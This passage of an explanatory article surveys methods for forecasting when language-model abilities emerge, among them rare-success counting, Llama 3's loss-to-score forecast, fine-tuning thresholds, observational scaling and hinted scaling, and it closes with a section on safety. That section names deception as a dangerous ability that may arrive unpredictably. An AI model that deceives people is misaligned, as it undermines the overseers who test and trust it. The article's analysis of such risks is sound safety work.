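where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. This is the same shape as OpenAI's HumanEval formula, with parameters in place of compute. Each question needed its own constants, because a model may solve the easy questions every time while still almost never solving the hard ones. Where a question had too few successes for a fit, they used the models' loss on the correct answer to estimate the success rate.

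They fitted the formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the average success rate of the largest:

| Test | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code-only series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed-text series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

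The paper's abstract cites only the first of these errors. The emoji test is the most interesting case, because people often cite it as an example of sudden ability, and an ordinary evaluation would score all of these models at about zero. But a model that names the right film once in 400 attempts can't do the task in any useful sense. The forecasts cover only the very beginning of the rise, before it becomes steep. They also extrapolate only slightly, since the largest model had just 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and about 2.6 times its training compute.

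Hu and colleagues also found abilities that their formula could not describe. On five of eight tests that required learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, the success rate grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step of a task follows their formula, the success rate on the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step holds back progress. This counts against a common explanation for sudden abilities, which is that the tasks have several steps.

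They suggest instead that a network may contain several ways of solving a task, and that a better one overtakes the others as the network grows. With invented numbers, suppose a model can use either a crude method or a general one. The table gives the success rate of each, and the model uses whichever is better:

| Relative size | Crude method | General method | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
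| 1 | 0.25% | almost 0 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 45% | 45% |

Both methods follow the formula exactly. Yet a forecaster who had seen only the two smallest models would predict about 3 percent for the largest and be wrong by a factor of 15. Measuring the small models more precisely wouldn't improve the prediction, because the general method contributes almost nothing to their successes. If this happens in real models, it is a serious obstacle to prediction. The evidence that it does is weak. Hu and colleagues have shown only that a formula with two methods fits their curves better, and a formula with more constants usually fits better. They acknowledge that the real mechanism is unknown.

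### From compute to loss to score

Meta made a forecast over a much longer distance for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the method:

1. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and measured their loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. It fitted a straight line relating this loss to compute and extended the line to the large model.
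2. It then plotted accuracy against the same loss, using both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve gave the accuracy that went with the predicted loss.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the loss on correct answers falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute and is 0.7 at 10²² FLOP. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the loss should be about 0.34. If older models with a loss near 0.34 got 90 percent of the questions right, the forecast for the new model is also 90 percent.

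Meta shows the result for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where the forecast was slightly too low. That is a good result given that the large model used 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small models, although it had only about 25 times the parameters. Meta also used the small models to choose the large model's size. Extending their trend gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best use of the compute, so Meta balanced the number of connections against the amount of text.

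Meta could make this forecast before the main training run, but it published the forecast together with the result and for only one benchmark, so readers can't tell how well the method did on others. The second step also requires models whose accuracy has already begun to rise. If every existing model scores at chance, the points show no S-curve, and the predicted loss can't be converted into a score.

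### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it for tasks on which all the available models score at chance, to predict the loss at which scores will start to rise. Meta's method does not provide this prediction.

They found that fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. In other words, fine-tuning moves the threshold towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. The method works backwards from this. The researchers fine-tuned many saved copies of a small model on different amounts of data, found the threshold for each amount, and fitted the curve

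E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at the threshold, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of where the ability will appear in models without any fine-tuning.

They ran the test on OpenLLaMA, a series of models with public training checkpoints. They fitted the curve to the version with 3 billion parameters and checked it against those with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one.

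An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a big difference in model size. In a separate forecast for Llama 2, Snell and colleagues equate a drop of about 0.15 with an increase from 70 to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, a drop of 0.1 corresponds very roughly to a threefold increase in parameters. Most of their errors were smaller than 0.1.

The method also predicts only a short way ahead. When the researchers left out the better copies of the small model, they could still predict the threshold on MMLU from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. The gap in compute was 3.9-fold on GSM8K, 2.3-fold on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge). Forecasts from weaker models failed. Snell and colleagues point out that this is far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast for GPT-4, which concerned problems that small models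 could already sometimes solve.

They also compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. The second version passed the MMLU threshold at a higher loss on a common test text, and the method correctly predicted this using only the models with 3 billion connections. A forecast based only on the number of connections would have missed the difference.

Snell and colleagues' most ambitious forecast concerns APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04 percent of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 percent. Snell and colleagues predict that a larger Llama 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. This is close to forecasting how many connections a model needs before an almost absent ability appears, which is impossible according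 to the popular claim. But nobody can check the prediction unless Meta trains a Llama 2 of that size on the same text, and Meta has moved on to newer models.

Fine-tuning also requires hundreds of examples of the task. Snell and colleagues don't know whether it speeds up the learning of a new skill or brings out one that the model already has. They warn that it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

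### Predicting one score from many others

A language model's scores on some tests can help predict its scores on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying factors that could account for them. One factor, roughly a model's general ability, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation. Three factors explained about 97 percent, with the second related mostly to mathematics and code and the third to programming.

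Within a model family, the general factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. An S-shaped function of a model's three factors then predicted its performance on a new test.

Ruan and colleagues fitted these curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and tested them on 30 that had used more. The tasks included four from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves only to still weaker models, because the others already scored too well. With so many models, the scores followed smooth S-curves, and models barely above chance were often enough to predict where the scores would rise steeply.

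They also looked at tests in which a model must take many actions to complete a task. On one, AgentBench, they accurately predicted the scores of the best performers, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, using only models at or below the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-4's advantage on this test was therefore about what one would expect from its advantage on ordinary benchmarks, especially in programming.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against future models. By September they had results for 20 new models. One of these, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 450 times the compute cut-off for the main group of models used to fit the formulas. They report that the forecasts for the emergent tasks were still accurate. This is stronger evidence than a held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that weren't yet public.

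But the forecasts start from the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone has to train the model first. For example, they use its scores on ordinary tests to predict how well it will unscramble words. They don't predict how well a model with a given number of connections will do. When Ruan and colleagues tried to predict the same tasks from training compute alone, the errors were much larger, probably because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute.

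### Giving small models part of the answer

The newest method makes a test easier in small steps. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a group at Stanford University gave models part of a worked solution, or a full solution with some words hidden. Models that scored near zero on the original questions scored higher the more help they received, and larger models needed less help to reach the same score.

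Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model must be given 60 percent of each solution to get a quarter of the problems right. A model with ten times the compute needs 40 percent to do as well, and one with a hundred times the compute needs 20 percent. If the trend continues, a model with a thousand times the compute will need no help. Results from the smaller models can therefore be used to predict when the ability will appear, even though those models score almost nothing without help.

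The best test used Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in compute. A stronger model that had seen the solution helped by influencing the choice of each token. Using results from models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the GSM8K score of a model with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same models' scores without help gave a prediction that was 13 points too low.

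This forecast covers a thousandfold increase in compute, for an ability that the small models barely showed. The increase in connections was much smaller, because the largest Delphi model has only 56 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers also tried the simpler hints on families of released models, using harder tests such as the AIME. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted that a model with 32 billion parameters would score nearly 100 percent. It scored 12 percent, and the forecast that used hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

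These forecasts were tested on held-out models whose scores were already known, and they were not registered in advance. Chance differences between training runs also greatly affected accuracy. The Delphi forecasts had a mean error of 3.3 points when they averaged several runs at most levels of compute, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each level.

The five methods differ most in what a forecaster needs before starting:

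| Method | Longest distance tested | Error | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rare successes | About 2.6 times the compute | 0.05% to 19% of the score | At least a few successes |
| Compute to loss to score | 3,800 times the compute | Slightly too low on one benchmark | Models already above chance |
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Up to 0.1 in loss | Hundreds of examples of the task |
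| Common factors | About 450 times the compute | Reported as accurate | The new model's other scores |
| Hints | 1,000 times the compute | 3 percentage points | Worked solutions and, for this result, a stronger model |

Researchers can't get hints from a stronger model for an ability that no model has yet. Van Adrichem and colleagues could do so because other models had long since learned to solve GSM8K. Hints that use only a written solution don't require a stronger model, but they were less reliable over long distances in the Delphi series.

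### Why some scores resist forecasting

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are often hard to forecast. The loss on the correct answer falls steadily, but whether a model gets the question right also depends on how much probability it gives the wrong options.

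Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets the whole 0.6, the model answers wrongly. The loss on the correct option is the same in both cases.

Increasing scale can even turn a right answer into a wrong one while the loss improves. A small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.10 and its closest rival 0.05, with the rest on words outside the options. A larger model that has learned both options are plausible might give them 0.20 and 0.30. Its loss on the correct option is lower, at 1.61 instead of 2.30, but it picks the rival.

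Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in five model families. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the probability by the total for all the answer options, and it fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

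Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because changes among the wrong options don't cancel out. The Brier score doesn't solve it either, because it also depends on the wrong options, and a metric can make a curve look smooth without making it easy to predict. The three researchers who had used the Brier score to smooth out jumps in 2023 also worked on this paper.

Meta's success on the same benchmark shows that the difficulty doesn't make prediction impossible. Meta predicted one overall score, using results from larger models already tested on the benchmark, while Schaeffer and colleagues studied individual questions. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. It is unclear whether this would work, because the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several powers of ten for any given probability of the correct one.

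The difficulties are not limited to multiple-choice tests. Lourie and colleagues (2025) found regular scaling in only a minority of the downstream tasks they examined, which test what a model can do rather than measure its loss. This is a good reason for caution about successful predictions, which often come from a handful of well-known benchmarks. A method that works on GSM8K and MMLU may fail on other tests, and developers have little reason to publish forecasts that went wrong.

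### Averages and single tests

Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than when they looked at one. Averaging largely removes the jumps seen on single tests, as it does with loss.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, a pace of about 7 points per six months. But in the six months from March to September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles unrelated to ARC Challenge, rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it.

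The rise between those two ARC-AGI-3 scores was very fast, but there was at least one score in between, the roughly 30 percent that the foundation reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. Someone who saw only the other two scores might take the rise for a sudden new ability.

Neither series isolates the effect of the number of connections. The models come from different companies, which changed the training text, the post-training and the amount of reasoning, and mostly kept the sizes secret. Part of a score can also come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. The same model, with no added connections, scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

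Even a steady trend in average performance can change speed. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Extending the earlier trend would have produced forecasts that were far too low.

### What unpredictability means for safety

The debate about prediction matters for safety because some abilities are dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that the steady fall in loss encourages developers to build larger models, but that it is hard to foresee what those models will do once released because specific abilities are unpredictable. Wei and colleagues warned that new risks could emerge with scale, as useful abilities do. Snell and colleagues list deception, helping with biological weapons and writing malicious software as examples of dangerous abilities. If nobody can predict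 when a model will be able to do these things, governments and developers may have no time to prepare.

The finding that some abilities improve at an increasing rate as models grow makes this worry more concrete. Hu and colleagues caution that a curve fitted to an ability's early improvement may be useless later if the network starts using a stronger method to solve the task. A developer who relied on the curve would then be confident in a wrong forecast, which may be more dangerous than having no forecast.

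The argument for reassurance is that many abilities show early signs. If a model's success rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 before the ability becomes noticeable, careful testing can detect the rise while the model is still too weak to do much harm. The forecasts for coding problems and GSM8K over a thousandfold increase in compute suggest that developers can sometimes see these signs well in advance. Developers could then prepare safeguards before training the larger model, or decide not to train it.

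Those early signs can be expensive to find. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a British AI Security Institute hacking test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At that price, the 100,000 attempts that Hu and colleagues allowed for each question would cost $300 million to $500 million. Testers might reduce the cost by giving the model a hint, such as carrying out the first part of a successful attack and seeing whether the model can finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this approach for tasks with many actions but have not tried it on safety tests.

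A low success rate can still be harmful. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. An attacker who can make that many attempts and easily tell which one worked doesn't need a reliable model. In such cases, the danger begins before the jump in scores that people call emergence.

Fine-tuning can make a model pass a threshold earlier, which is the effect Snell and colleagues use to predict the threshold. If a developer tests a model with ordinary prompts and then publishes its parameters, someone else may be able to train the missing ability into it with a few hundred examples. A safety test that includes fine-tuning would therefore give a better idea of what the model could be made to do.

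Predictable averages give a rough idea of how fast models are improving, which helps in deciding how often to test them and how soon stronger safeguards may be necessary. But a forecast that next year's best model will score 15 points higher on an index doesn't show whether it will be able to break into a computer network. A dangerous ability could appear without any visible change in the trend in averages.

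One practical response is to increase scale in small steps. The shortest range over which Snell and colleagues could predict a threshold was about a doubling of compute. A developer who wanted a thousandfold increase could double compute ten times and run tests after each doubling. This would be slow and costly, and competition between companies discourages it. The tests would also detect only the abilities that somebody had thought to test for.
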